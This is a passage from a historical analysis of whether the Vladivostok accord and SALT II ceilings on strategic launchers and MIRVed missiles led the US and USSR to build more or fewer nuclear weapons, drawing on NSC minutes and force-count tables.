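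The two sides discussed a tighter limit on the Soviet Union's heavy missiles but dropped it. On the second day at Vladivostok, Brezhnev proposed banning bomber-carried missiles with a range over 3,000 kilometres. Ford offered to agree if the Soviet Union would put MIRVs on no more than 200 of its heavy missiles. Kissinger told Brezhnev that a limit of 200 instead of 300 would make no difference to the strategic balance but would be a great help politically in the United States.

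The Soviet delegation argued about this in front of the Americans, whose note-taker recorded the gist in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1974). Ambassador Dobrynin wanted to accept the limit. He told his colleagues that Kissinger was right and that the Soviet Union would not want to put MIRVs on more than 200. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko said such a limit was out of the question. Brezhnev thought that Dobrynin might be correct but that the Soviet Union should keep the right to exceed the number.

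After a break of almost an hour, the two sides gave up both restrictions. Kissinger then said he would bet any amount that the Soviet Union would not put MIRVs on more than 200 heavy missiles and that the United States would not build the long-range missiles for its bombers. He added, "But it seems that weapons designers have won."

Kissinger would have lost the first half of the bet within about five years. Podvig's table has 218 MIRVed heavy missiles in 1979 and 278 in 1980, and the number stayed at 278 for the rest of the decade. He was right about the United States, which declared no air-launched ballistic missiles of any kind in 1979.

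This is the best evidence in the force counts that a looser limit led to more weapons than a tighter one would have. If the Soviet Union had accepted Ford's offer and kept to it, it would have had 78 fewer MIRVed heavy missiles. But this isn't quite the effect the critics described, because the accord had no separate limit on MIRVed heavy missiles for Soviet planners to aim at. The Soviet Union already had nearly 300 launchers for the SS-9, the heavy missile that the SS-18 replaced, and with no rule against doing so, it put the new missile in all of them.

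It is unclear why Dobrynin was wrong. He may not have known what the armed forces wanted, or the plan may have grown after 1974. A well-informed official on each side thought 200 was enough, and both underestimated the number by more than a quarter. By 1979 the Soviet Union was using a right that Brezhnev had kept but his ambassador had not expected it to use.

### The American breach of November 1986

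The United States reached its own MIRV limits through submarines. In the summer of 1985 it had 550 Minuteman IIIs and 640 MIRVed missiles at sea, a total of 1,190. In September the seventh Trident submarine, the *Alaska*, began sea trials, which is when SALT II started counting a submarine's launchers. Its 24 tubes would have raised the total to 1,214, a problem FAS had pointed out in advance, so Reagan ordered the navy to dismantle an older Poseidon submarine with 16 tubes. That left the United States with 1,198 MIRVed missiles at the end of the year, according to *Nuclear weapons*, the previous year's SIPRI chapter by Arkin, Burrows and colleagues.

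The eighth Trident submarine, the *Nevada*, was due to start its trials in May 1986, and Reagan decided to retire two more Poseidons. The White House said this was to save money, and one of the two had run aground in the Irish Sea that April. The total went back to 1,190 (1,198 + 24 − 32). The three retired submarines had 48 tubes between them, which matches the number of American weapons that Bumpers' aide said had been dismantled.

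Here the limit of 1,200 acted as a constraint. If the navy had been using it as a planning target, it could have timed its orders so that the force levelled off at 1,200. Instead it kept building the Tridents it wanted, and Reagan had to give something up each time one put to sea. The loss may have been small, since the Poseidons were ageing and expensive to overhaul. The United States had 550 MIRVed ICBMs in both 1979 and 1986, 270 below the limit of 820. The MX did not change this number, because in 1985 Congress restricted it to 50 missiles in existing Minuteman III silos.

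The last limit to be broken was the combined limit of 1,320 on MIRVed missiles and bombers with cruise missiles. With 1,190 MIRVed missiles, the United States could have 130 such bombers under it. The Air Force had been fitting B-52s with cruise missiles since the early 1980s, and the 131st would take the total to 1,321.

Reagan had announced in May 1986 that he would no longer be bound by the treaty, so the remaining question was when the bomber would be ready. According to the 1987 SIPRI chapter, the schedule slipped during the year more for political than technical reasons, apparently to keep the breach away from a possible summit. On 12 November workers pushed the aircraft out of its hangar in San Antonio, Texas. Under the treaty's text a converted bomber counted once it left the workshop, so the United States exceeded the limit that day. The administration preferred to date the breach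 to 28 November, when the bomber flew to its operational base.

Poindexter's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* (1986), which the White House staff prepared for Reagan that week, calls the date the bomber became operational "somewhat arbitrary" and recommends 27 November to avoid conflict with NATO meetings in December. It also records that Reagan's advisers had unanimously decided against retiring anything to compensate. Two more Poseidon submarines were due for overhaul, and retiring one would have made room for another 16 bombers.

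The United States could therefore have stayed within the limit for some months with little military loss. The Pentagon's draft of a public statement, attached to the memorandum, argued that the Poseidons were worth keeping, but most of it listed Soviet violations: a prohibited new missile, coded test data, too many delivery vehicles, and a radar that broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences. So the breach is weak evidence that the limit of 1,320 had been holding back a much larger American force. It also counts against the idea that the limit had been giving the administration political cover for its programmes, since an administration that valued such cover would not have given it up for one bomber.

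Most of those who objected saw the limit as a restraint on the Soviet Union. Sam Nunn, who had made his vote for SALT II depend on higher defence spending, said breaking the limit would give the Soviet Union a military advantage because of its capacity to produce missiles in the near term. In August the House of Representatives had voted 225 to 186 to forbid spending on weapons that would exceed the SALT limits, although the final legislation only urged the president to comply with them.

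In place of the treaty, Reagan promised that the United States would not deploy more delivery vehicles than the Soviet Union, as long as the threat did not change significantly. According to the year-end series, this allowed the United States to add about 550. A year later it had added 44.

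## Did the competition move to what the ceilings did not count?

Between the end of 1974 and the end of 1985, the United States lost 141 strategic launchers and bombers and gained about 2,400 warheads. The Soviet Union gained 115 launchers and bombers and about 7,200 warheads. Both governments had decided to put several warheads on each missile before anyone agreed on a ceiling, and those decisions explain most of the growth in warheads. The totals therefore can't establish the diversion that critics described, in which a limit on one thing pushes effort into another. The best evidence of diversion concerns American cruise missiles, and the rebuilding of Soviet silos is weaker evidence.

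### Warheads on a nearly constant number of launchers

The totals below come from *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1946-1989*, a working paper by Norris and Cochran that the Natural Resources Defense Council published in 1990. The warhead totals include bombs and missiles carried by bombers.

| End of year | US launchers and bombers | US warheads | US warheads per launcher | Soviet launchers and bombers | Soviet warheads | Soviet warheads per launcher |
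|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1970 | 2,100 | 5,239 | 2.5 | 1,985 | 2,216 | 1.1 |
| 1974 | 2,106 | 9,587 | 4.6 | 2,423 | 2,795 | 1.2 |
| 1979 | 2,086 | 10,800 | 5.2 | 2,548 | 6,571 | 2.6 |
| 1985 | 1,965 | 11,974 | 6.1 | 2,538 | 10,012 | 3.9 |

About four-fifths of the American increase after 1974 was on submarines, and two-thirds of the Soviet increase was on land-based missiles. The Soviet figures are probably somewhat high, because Norris and Cochran assume that each MIRVed ICBM carried as many warheads as it could or as the treaties allowed. A revised edition, *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1945-1996* (Norris and Cochran 1997), changes the Soviet totals for these years by no more than about 5 per cent. The Pentagon published lower numbers, partly because it counted fewer bomber weapons, but they show the same pattern. It counted 7,650 American and 2,500 Soviet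 warheads in mid-1974, and 9,000 and 7,000 at the start of 1981.

Podvig's archival data show that the number of warheads on Soviet MIRVed ICBMs grew more than tenfold between 1975 and 1985. In 1975 the Soviet Union had 86 of these missiles: 16 SS-18s with eight warheads each, 60 SS-19s with six and 10 SS-17s with four. Together they carried 528 warheads. In 1985 it had 778: 278 SS-18s with ten warheads each, 360 SS-19s with six and 140 SS-17s with four. Together they carried 5,500. Over the same decade the total number of Soviet ICBM launchers fell by 189.

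Only 556 of the added warheads came from increasing the SS-18's load from eight to ten. The other 4,400 or so came from deploying more MIRVed missiles, which the sub-limits in the Vladivostok accord and SALT II did count. So the aggregate ceiling missed nearly all of this growth, but only about a ninth of it was not covered by any launcher limit.

### Accuracy and throw weight

Neither agreement limited accuracy. Engineers measure it by the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads should land. The distance at which an explosion produces a given blast pressure grows with the cube root of its yield, so halving that radius does as much against a hardened silo as multiplying the yield by eight.

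Both countries gained a great deal by this measure. Podvig gives a radius of about 700 metres for the first SS-18 and 370 metres for the improved version that entered service in 1979, a change equivalent to nearly a sevenfold increase in yield. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council* show that in September 1974 Deputy Secretary of Defense William Clements said the Pentagon planned to double the yield of the Minuteman III's warheads and hoped to double their accuracy. Between December 1979 and February 1983 the Air Force replaced the 170-kiloton warheads on 300 of these missiles with 335-kiloton ones, which improved up to 900 warheads without changing any number that SALT counted.

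But the Soviet gains were smaller than Americans feared. American intelligence thought the improved missiles had an error radius of 220 to 280 metres, while Soviet planners put it at 350 to 400. In 1981 American intelligence estimated that a Soviet attack could destroy 75 to 80 per cent of the Minuteman silos. By Podvig's calculation, the Soviet Union barely reached that capability in 1991.

The Soviet Union also passed up a chance to exploit the lack of a limit on accuracy. Between 1978 and 1980 it tested a warhead that used radar to steer itself to the target, and planners had considered putting such warheads on the SS-18 and SS-19. It shelved the project in 1980 and revived it four years later, but never deployed the warhead. If the ceilings had strongly pushed Soviet effort towards accuracy, this project should have been among the first to benefit.

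Throw weight is a better candidate for where the competition moved. The Interim Agreement of 1972 barred new silos but let each side enlarge existing ones by 15 per cent. Kissinger told the NSC that Brezhnev had at first wanted no modifications, but that the Soviet foreign minister had to withdraw this the next day and insist on the 15 per cent. According to William Colby, the director of central intelligence, the Soviet Union then rebuilt silos for missiles with at least double the throw weight of the SS-11. Schlesinger said the new missiles had three or four times the SS-11's throw weight.

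SALT II partly closed this route. The treaty text from the American Presidency Project defines a heavy ICBM as one with a greater launch weight or throw weight than the heaviest light ICBM already deployed. That missile was the SS-19. Since neither side could add launchers for heavy missiles, no new light missile could be larger than the SS-19. The treaty thus limited the throw weight of each missile but not a country's total.

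### Cruise missiles and the Backfire

The Interim Agreement did not cover bombers or the missiles they carried. At the September 1974 meeting, Kissinger said he had been asking the Pentagon to show that it could launch missiles from aircraft, a capability that worried Soviet negotiators. Schlesinger said the Air Force would launch a missile from a C-5 transport, first over desert and then over the ocean, as a demonstration for the Soviet Union and not as part of a full programme. The Air Force was also developing an air-launched cruise missile. When Clements stressed its importance, Kissinger said, "I have been trying to keep it going."

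So a senior official was supporting a weapon that the existing agreement did not limit. He seems to have wanted leverage, though, since he and Clements both spoke of how much the Soviet Union disliked such weapons. Diversion and bargaining are hard to separate here because a weapon makes a better bargaining chip when no agreement yet restricts it, and bargaining chips often end up in service, as Scoville had observed of MIRVs.

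By the end of the 1980s the United States had deployed about 1,600 air-launched cruise missiles. The number of American bombers fell from 376 in 1980 to 297 in 1985, while the weapons assigned to them rose from 3,568 to 4,104. Retiring older aircraft may explain some of the increase in weapons per bomber.

Negotiators were already trying to limit these missiles by November 1975, when an American draft, in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975), would have banned them from every aircraft except heavy bombers. SALT II restricted how many bombers could carry long-range cruise missiles but left plenty of room for the missiles themselves. Each such bomber counted as one toward the combined limit of 1,320, and the United States could have had 130 of them in 1986. At twenty missiles each, they would have carried 2,600, about 1,000 more than the United States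 eventually deployed.

The Backfire, a Soviet bomber with a disputed range, stayed outside the total. *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*, a case study that Air Force colonel Croker wrote for a State Department seminar in 1979–80, traces the dispute. Early estimates put the bomber's maximum range at 4,775 to 5,200 nautical miles, enough for a one-way flight to the United States, but the Soviet Union had no tanker fleet to get it home. The Soviets divided the bombers about equally between long-range aviation and the navy. Croker considered the Backfire the best Soviet aircraft for low-level strikes in Europe and at sea.

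In 1973 Paul Nitze tried to get the Backfire bomber counted, but Kissinger told the American delegation to drop the matter. After Vladivostok, Kissinger told reporters that the Backfire would not count as a heavy bomber, then let the delegation argue that it should. The Soviet delegation refused, since counting the Backfire would have forced the Soviet Union to give up other weapons. At Vienna, Brezhnev instead assured Carter, outside the treaty, that the Soviet Union would build no more than 30 a year and would not give the aircraft intercontinental range.

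Leaving the Backfire out of the ceiling could have mattered, because Colby had estimated in 1974 that it might add as many as 250 delivery vehicles to the Soviet total by 1985, about a tenth of the 2,400 ceiling. But Western observers had seen a prototype on the ground in July 1970, nearly two years before the first SALT agreements, so the ceiling allowed the Backfire but did not lead the Soviet Union to develop it.

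### Did launcher limits increase the load on each launcher?

The United States also began deploying MIRVs before the ceilings existed. American missile launchers had levelled off at 1,710 by 1967, five years before any agreement limited them. The first Minuteman III went on alert in August 1970, and the first submarine with Poseidon missiles went on patrol in March 1971. As the table shows, the American total grew by about 4,300 warheads in the four years before Vladivostok and by only 2,400 in the eleven years after it.

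The timing of the talks may help explain why there was no early limit on MIRVs. According to an encyclopedia article, *SALT Treaties*, the start of the talks slipped from autumn 1968 to late 1969. The United States successfully tested MIRVs during the delay, about five years ahead of the Soviet Union, and the article attributes the lack of restrictions to this. On that account, the negotiators did not restrict MIRVs because the United States already had them, so MIRVs were not a response to a gap in the agreement.

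This doesn't rule out a later effect, because a limit on launchers gives designers a reason to put more on each one, as Garwin argued about the MX. But that reason applies only when a country has no launchers to spare.

The United States was below the overall limit of 2,400, so that limit can hardly have forced it to economize on launchers. The MIRV sub-limits did restrict it by 1985, but by then the navy was replacing the Poseidon, which carried up to ten warheads, with the Trident I, which carried up to eight. If a shortage of permitted launchers had been driving the design, the new missile should have carried more warheads than the old one, since SALT II allowed up to fourteen on any submarine missile.

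A smaller American decision did follow the expected pattern. Before the navy withdrew its last ten Polaris submarines around 1980, its Poseidon missiles carried about nine warheads each on average. Norris and Cochran report that the navy then added warheads to some of the Poseidons. It probably withdrew the Polaris submarines mainly because they were old. Still, the case shows that planners with fewer launchers sometimes compensate by putting more warheads on the ones they have left.

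A limit should have affected the Soviet side more, because the Interim Agreement stopped new silos while the Soviet force was still growing. Kissinger argued that digging new silos cost less than modifying old ones, so he inferred from the large conversion programme that the freeze had significantly reduced the number of Soviet launchers. Fred Iklé, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, answered that new and modified silos cost about the same.

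If Kissinger was right, the freeze diverted some money from new launchers to larger payloads for existing ones, which would also mean that it worked on the launchers it counted. Podvig's evidence weakens this explanation. Soviet designers had begun work on all three MIRVed missiles by 1970, and two were meant for modified versions of existing silos. The freeze may have affected how many silos the Soviet Union converted, but it came too late to explain why Soviet leaders chose MIRVs.

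Fixed launcher numbers can also make a given stock of warheads more dangerous. Schlesinger told the NSC that adding destructive power while the number of targets stayed constant could produce "a growing temptation to strike first". An attacker could then aim more warheads at each silo. Schelling made the same criticism of the 1972 freeze. By this argument, SALT could have made the balance less stable even without causing anyone to build more warheads.

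The OSD Historical Office goes further. Its history presents the failure to achieve stability as a central critique of SALT II, then itself concludes that the arms race "was in fact exacerbated". Its reasons are that SALT did not limit MIRV technology and explicitly allowed modernization. This is too harsh on SALT II, which did limit the number of MIRVed missiles and the warheads on each. At most, these reasons show that SALT failed to stop a race in MIRVs. To make the race worse, an agreement must lead someone to build more of them or build them sooner.

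Kissinger came closest to providing that evidence. He told the NSC that one could reasonably argue that the administration had used SALT I to speed up American programmes, and that Congress would not have funded Trident, accuracy improvements and other work without the agreement. He was describing how the administration won support for its programmes, and the minutes contain no budget records to support his claim. But it carries some weight because he had negotiated the agreement and had little reason to volunteer the point.

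### Leaving American strengths uncounted

Some recent historians think American officials deliberately used arms limits to divert the competition to things the limits did not cover. John Maurer distinguishes "cooperative arms controllers", who wanted to limit destabilizing weapons on both sides, from "competitive arms controllers", who wanted to limit Soviet advantages while protecting American ones. He puts Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation to SALT I, and Secretary of State William Rogers in the first group, and Melvin Laird in the second. In *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), the political scientist Brendan Green similarly argues that American leaders used arms control to move the competition away from numbers, where the Soviet Union did well, and towards technology, where the United States was ahead.

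James Cameron extends the argument to the following decade in *Negotiating Primacy*. The Reagan administration treated large Soviet land-based missiles as the main danger to stability and gave priority to cutting them. It described its own new bombers, cruise missiles and Trident II missiles as stabilizing because they could survive an attack, and played down their growing ability to destroy Soviet silos. Soviet negotiators similarly proposed in 1982 to ban long-range cruise missiles and limit new missile submarines, while protecting their own land-based missiles from cuts.

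The two forces differed enough to make improving missile accuracy worthwhile. By American estimates for 1980, the Soviet Union had 75 per cent of its strategic warheads on land-based missiles and 20 per cent on submarines. The United States had 24 per cent on land and 50 per cent at sea. Better accuracy on both sides would therefore endanger a much larger share of the Soviet force.

The 1974 minutes support this reading in places. Clements put the American technological lead at eight to ten years. Kissinger said American proposals had mainly constrained Soviet programmes, and that apart from MIRVs the United States had made "essentially no efforts" to control qualitative improvements such as accuracy. Schlesinger's remarks fit less well. He said that increases in warheads and throw weight were bad for both sides, and he was willing to give up a large new missile that the United States had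 not yet built if the Soviet Union would show restraint.

Schelling hoped that a better unit, such as the area a country's warheads could destroy, would leave less room to divert the competition into what was not counted. But if Maurer, Green and Cameron are right, a government will resist a unit that measures an advantage it wants to keep. The United States would probably have objected to a strict limit on accuracy for the same reason that the Soviet Union objected to one on throw weight.

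### The caps on warheads per missile

Defenders of SALT II could answer that the treaty directly limited how far either side could exploit the launcher rule. Its cap of ten warheads per missile held the Soviet Union's 308 heavy missiles to 3,080 warheads. Before the treaty, according to Podvig, Soviet planners considered a version of the SS-18 with as many as 38 warheads. With that load, the 308 missiles would have carried 11,704 warheads, more than the whole Soviet strategic force had in 1985. Planners also considered putting 18 warheads on the SS-19, three times its actual load.

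Podvig calls the cap a successful case of arms control but doubts that it was decisive. The Soviet Union may have dropped these designs because they were impractical. If one missile carried thirty-eight warheads instead of ten, each would have to be much smaller, and with the accuracy of the time, small warheads would have been of little use against silos.

The cap looks more useful against a less extreme design. In 1977–78 planners considered putting nineteen of the self-steering warheads on a missile of the SS-18's class. Each would have had a yield of 500 kilotons, the same as each of the ten warheads the SS-18 actually carried. With this design, 308 missiles would have carried 5,852 warheads, 2,772 more than the treaty allowed. The cap would have forbidden this even if the guidance had worked perfectly, but the Soviet Union shelved the warhead, so the cap may never have been needed to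 prevent it.

The Soviet Union's next version of the SS-18 suggests that ten warheads per missile was close to what it wanted. Deployment began in 1988, more than a year after the United States had abandoned the SALT limits. The new version still carried ten warheads, but with a yield of 800 kilotons each and an accuracy of 220 metres. Soviet leaders had approved its development in 1983, while both governments were still informally observing the treaty, so the cap may have shaped the design. But they chose not to order a version with more warheads later, though they presumably could have.

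The United States gave up little. Its cap of three warheads on each Minuteman III held its 550 missiles to 1,650 warheads, though they might have carried 3,850 at the tested load of seven. The conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly complained in *Brown's Deceit on Warhead Limits* that the treaty meanwhile let the Soviet Union have 6,152 warheads on its MIRVed ICBMs. The comparison was accurate for land-based missiles but left out the submarines that carried about half of the American warheads.

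Each side checked the other's compliance with the caps by watching flight tests. An agreed statement to the treaty, reproduced in Law Insider's *Agreed Statement*, barred either side from testing a missile after 1 May 1979 with more release manoeuvres than the number of warheads it was allowed to carry. Without this rule, a country could have released ten warheads in a test and then practised releasing nine more without dropping anything.

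## Would a lower ceiling, or none, have meant fewer weapons?

Whether the ceilings added weapons depends on what the two countries would have built without them. With no agreement, each would have built according to its own plans and its fears about the other's plans. Or they might have agreed on lower ceilings, which American officials considered from 1972 and Carter proposed in March 1977.

### The forecasts behind Ford's claim

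Ford relied on intelligence projections when he claimed that the ceilings were well below the forces otherwise expected. On 2 December 1974, according to the minutes of the National Security Council (1974), he said that the minimum, median and maximum projections of Soviet launchers were all above the limit. Colby said the same was true of MIRVed missiles. But when Ford asked how much of this they could safely release, Colby warned that many of the projections rested on judgement and "might be open to attack".

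The following month, Colby estimated that without the accord the Soviet Union would have about 2,600 delivery vehicles in the 1980s, according to the National Security Council (1975) minutes for 29 January. His analysts thought that to stay within 2,400, it would deploy fewer mobile missiles, dismantle the silos at two SS-11 bases and retire its Bison bombers. They therefore expected the accord to prevent about 200 launchers, or 8 per cent of the total. They also expected about 500 fewer MIRVed missiles, which implies roughly 1,800 without the accord.

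Lodal and Sonnenfeldt wrote in their fact sheet that the accord would hold Soviet deployments to "substantially lower numbers" than recent estimates. That was fair for MIRVed missiles but overstated the reduction in the total. Colby's analysts had a view of the total close to that of John Lehman, the SALT II critic who thought that only 200 to 300 old missiles were at stake.

### What the analysts assumed

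At an NSC meeting in September 1974, whose minutes the State Department published, Colby had explained that his analysts' best estimate assumed the Soviet Union would keep to the launcher limits of the Interim Agreement indefinitely, although that agreement was due to expire in 1977. If the estimate Ford saw used the same assumption, its middle projection described a world in which the 1972 ceiling on missiles survived, not one without ceilings. The estimate appears to have used it. The Interim Agreement allowed about 2,350 Soviet missile launchers, and the Soviet Union had about 140 bombers, for a total of 2,490. Mobile missiles, which the agreement did not limit, could account for the rest of the 2,600. With no limits of any kind, the best estimate would presumably have been higher.

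Colby's high projection assumed that the limits would lapse, but it also assumed that Soviet designers would pursue every attractive option and succeed in pushing the limits of technology, and that the Soviet Union would deploy missiles year after year at about its fastest rate ever. Carl Duckett of the CIA put the earlier peak at 265 new silos a year. Four years at that rate would add more than a thousand silos. The projection is therefore a useful upper bound but a poor prediction.

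Analysts also tended to assume that American actions would not change Soviet plans. An essay in the CIA's *Watching the Bear* criticizes this assumption and points out that Soviet programmes may have been partly a response to American ones. The United States might also have built more without the accord, and Kissinger told Brezhnev in October 1974 that it would. If Soviet leaders had responded with still more missiles, both forces could have exceeded the best estimates.

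Harold Brown doubted that Soviet leaders responded much to American restraint. In a remark that Kissinger quoted in Time's *The Detente Dilemma*, Brown said that the Soviet Union kept building whether the United States built or stopped. If he was right, the Soviet force would have been much the same whatever the United States did, and the analysts lost little by ignoring the interaction between the two sides.

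### How the forecasts turned out

American analysts had been wrong in both directions before. In the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, they expected far more Soviet missiles than appeared. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* recounts how they struggled in the 1960s to gauge how large the Soviet ICBM force would become. Ford relied on projections from a third period. In 1989, CIA reviewers concluded that estimates made between 1974 and 1986 had overstated the pace of Soviet modernization, according to documents collected in Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*.

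Some of Colby's figures show the same error. In September 1974 he reported signs that the Soviet Union would convert 601 SS-11 silos for its new missiles and about 300 SS-9 silos for the SS-18, about 900 in all, but it stopped at 818. Other forecasts overestimated by more. Podvig mentions projections of as many as 14,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s, but his own data imply a little over 6,000 in 1985.

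The analysts expected the Soviet Union to have about 1,800 MIRVed missiles of all types without the accord and no more than 1,320 with it. It had only 1,154 at the end of 1986, so the Vladivostok limit can't have stopped it from building more. SALT II's tighter limit of 1,200 may explain part of the gap, but the analysts probably also overestimated how fast Soviet factories would work. If so, the accord prevented far fewer than 500 missiles.

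### The launchers that the Soviet Union retired

Retirements are a more direct measure of what the limits prevented, because without the limits the Soviet Union could have kept its old launchers alongside the new ones. The largest group was retired under the Interim Agreement, when the Soviet Union dismantled about 210 launchers for the SS-7 and SS-8, ICBMs from the early 1960s, in exchange for its extra submarine tubes.

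In the 1980s the Soviet Union removed about 100 SS-11 missiles as the mobile SS-25 arrived. It also stopped using about a dozen Yankee-class submarines, with 16 tubes each, as missile carriers to make room for newer ones, and scrapped some of its Bison bombers. Together these come to roughly 500 launchers, which fits the figure Senator Bumpers' aide gave in 1986.

The Soviet Union would surely have retired some of these weapons anyway because of their age. Most carried a single warhead, so keeping all 500 would have added only about 5 per cent to the 10,000 warheads it had in 1985. The limits probably did hold down the number of Soviet launchers, but mainly by removing the least important ones.

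### Four years without American observance

After the United States exceeded the SALT limits in November 1986, the two countries had no agreed limit on long-range forces that both still observed until Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed START on 31 July 1991. For that treaty, the two governments exchanged lists of their forces as of 1 September 1990. Their totals had barely changed since the declarations of June 1979. The American total fell from 2,283 delivery vehicles to 2,246, and the Soviet total from 2,504 to 2,500.

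The table compares the MIRV categories at the end of 1986 with the START lists, using SALT II's categories for both.

| What is counted | SALT II limit | US, end of 1986 | US, Sept. 1990 | USSR, end of 1986 | USSR, Sept. 1990 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MIRVed missiles | 1,200 | 1,190 | 1,222 | 1,154 | 1,200 |
| MIRVed missiles plus cruise-missile bombers | 1,320 | 1,321 | 1,411 | 1,194 | 1,299 |
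| MIRVed ICBMs | 820 | 550 | 550 | 818 | 744 |

The United States added 32 MIRVed missiles and 58 bombers with cruise missiles, which took its force 7 per cent above the limit of 1,320. So the limit had been keeping the American force smaller, but not by much.

The Soviet total of 1,200 MIRVed missiles exactly matches the SALT II limit, even though the Soviet Union had 74 fewer MIRVed ICBMs than in 1986 and 120 more MIRVed missiles on submarines. The match may be a coincidence, or Soviet planners may still have been keeping to the treaty's numbers, as their government had said it would for the time being. If they were, the Soviet figures are not evidence of how a government behaves without a ceiling.

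Both countries were still building weapons. The Soviet Union was deploying new missiles in silos, on railway cars and on road vehicles, all covered in the CIA's estimate of late 1988. The United States was introducing the MX and the Trident II. Both countries were mostly replacing old weapons with new ones, as they had under the ceilings.

This is only weak evidence about what would have happened without an accord in 1974. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed in outline on 1,600 delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads each, so planners on both sides had reason to expect cuts. In 1974 the Soviet Union was only starting to deploy MIRVs, relations were about to get worse, and the two sides had not agreed on any reductions. If the talks had collapsed then, the result could have been much more building than followed the end of observance in 1986.

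### How American officials arrived at the Soviet level

According to the OSD Historical Office, Kissinger's interagency panel compared three equal ceilings in 1972, set at the American level of 2,200 delivery vehicles, the Soviet level of 2,500, and about 1,500. Kissinger thought the Soviet level would be the easiest to negotiate but doubted Congress would pay to reach it. The American level would require the Soviet Union to cut its heavy missiles, and he doubted it would do so alone. He thought 1,500 would improve the strategic balance, but the panel had not studied it enough to propose it.

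Kissinger took these options to Nixon in early 1973. According to the State Department's minutes, he said a ceiling of 2,500 would give the United States a right to build up, and that it was hard to say whether the right would be real or theoretical. Nixon answered, "Not much question, it sure is theoretical." At breakfast just before, two senators who usually supported military spending had warned him of trouble over defence in the Senate.

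Kissinger also argued for a lower number. He expected American forces to shrink anyway as weapons became more complex and expensive, so a ceiling of about 2,000 would suit American plans. He was less sure about 1,500, because smaller forces might be easier to destroy and the main threat came from accurate MIRVed warheads, not the number of launchers.

Nearly two years before Vladivostok, then, American leaders did not expect to use the extra room that a ceiling at the Soviet level would give them. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that they chose a high number to allow a buildup.

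American officials went on considering lower levels. In January 1974 Kissinger wanted to propose a ceiling that would start at 2,350 and fall to 2,000 over ten years. The Pentagon preferred 1,700 that year. Its officials thought that this would require the Soviet Union to remove several hundred launchers and forgo the SS-18, while the United States could carry out its planned programmes and retire only older weapons. Soviet negotiators would have had good reason to refuse.

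At a National Security Council meeting after the summit, Ford said he would have liked "1700 or 2000, but these were negotiations". Kissinger told the meeting that the total would have been even higher without the agreement. He also said the United States could have got a lower limit on MIRVs only by having a large programme of its own.

The United States probably could not have negotiated a lower ceiling. The Soviet Union had about 2,500 delivery vehicles, and Brezhnev wanted 2,400 and had already conceded equal totals. Kissinger had told Nixon in early 1973 that the B-1 and Trident gave the United States little leverage over numbers, because it planned to retire older weapons as the new ones arrived.

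His claim about MIRVs is open to doubt, because the United States had never tested it by offering much in exchange. In September 1973 two members of his staff, Philip Odeen and Helmut Sonnenfeldt, complained that the MIRV options before the panel required little or no American sacrifice but would have made the Soviet Union stop at least one new missile. They thought the United States would have to limit some real programmes of its own to get serious limits on Soviet ones. The Pentagon refused to curtail any strategic programme it was developing.

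A lower total would not have removed many warheads. If the limit had been 1,700 and the MIRV sub-limit had stayed the same, the Soviet Union would have had to give up about 840 launchers in 1985. It would have chosen its oldest, mostly with one warhead each, and lost about 8 per cent of its warheads. The United States would have had to give up about 265 launchers and could have taken them all from its single-warhead Minuteman IIs, losing about 2 per cent of its warheads.

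### Carter's proposal of March 1977

Carter entered office wanting lower numbers than Ford had accepted. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* to its volume on SALT II reports that he spoke of "wiping the slate clean" of Kissinger's packages. *Beyond Parity* says he intended a lower total to begin a general reduction in nuclear arsenals.

Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, took the proposal to Moscow at the end of March. It would have cut the total to between 1,800 and 2,000 and limited heavy missiles to 150, about half the number the Soviet Union had. It would also have limited flight tests, banned new types of ICBM and capped the range of cruise missiles at 2,500 kilometres. The table compares its main numbers with those of the agreements that came before and after it.

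| What the limit covered | Vladivostok, 1974 | Carter's proposal, 1977 | SALT II, 1979 | START, 1991 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All delivery vehicles | 2,400 | 1,800–2,000 | 2,400, then 2,250 | 1,600 |
| MIRVed missiles | 1,320 | 1,100–1,200 | 1,200 | – |
| MIRVed ICBMs | – | 550 | 820 | – |
| Heavy ICBMs | – | 150 | 308 | 154 |

Vance also brought a fallback proposal to sign the Vladivostok limits and postpone the disputes over cruise missiles and the Backfire bomber. Soviet leaders rejected both proposals, saying that neither matched what they thought they had agreed at Vladivostok. The Federation of American Scientists recounts the talks from the summit onwards.

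The terms are enough to explain the refusal. The limit of 550 MIRVed ICBMs equalled the number of Minuteman IIIs the United States had, so it would not have required the United States to scrap any existing missiles. The Soviet Union would have had to scrap half of its heavy missiles and abandon much of a silo programme that was well under way. In return, the United States would mainly have given up the MX, which was years from production. Brezhnev had also argued with his generals over Vladivostok and was unwilling to discard what he had won.

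Carter's approach made a Soviet refusal more likely. Kissinger had warned Ford in 1974 that the Soviet system could hardly change a position once it had adopted one, and that a new American idea had to reach Brezhnev privately before his officials could attack it. Carter instead announced his hopes for deep cuts publicly. *Jimmy Carter and SALT II* (American Diplomacy, 1996) describes his wish to bring greater candour and a concern for human rights into foreign policy. Vance arrived in Moscow only weeks after Carter had written to Andrei Sakharov, the best-known Soviet dissident.

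The two sides returned to the Vladivostok framework and eventually settled on 2,250, a cut of about 6 per cent. Carter got a limit of 1,200 on MIRVed missiles, the upper end of the range he had proposed, but the limit on MIRVed ICBMs was 820 and the Soviet Union kept all its heavy missiles.

This proposal is the best available example of a lower ceiling that would have meant considerably fewer weapons. It would have allowed the Soviet Union 150 SS-18s with ten warheads each and 400 SS-19s with six, or 3,900 warheads in total. In 1985 the Soviet Union had 5,500 on its MIRVed ICBMs, so the proposal would have prevented about 1,600. (The Soviet Union might have replaced some of these with missiles on submarines, for which the proposal left plenty of room.) That is about twice as many warheads as the Soviet Union would have lost by going down to 1,700 launchers, so the sub-limits on MIRVed and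 heavy ICBMs mattered more than the limit on total launchers.

### Did a high cap help the later cuts?

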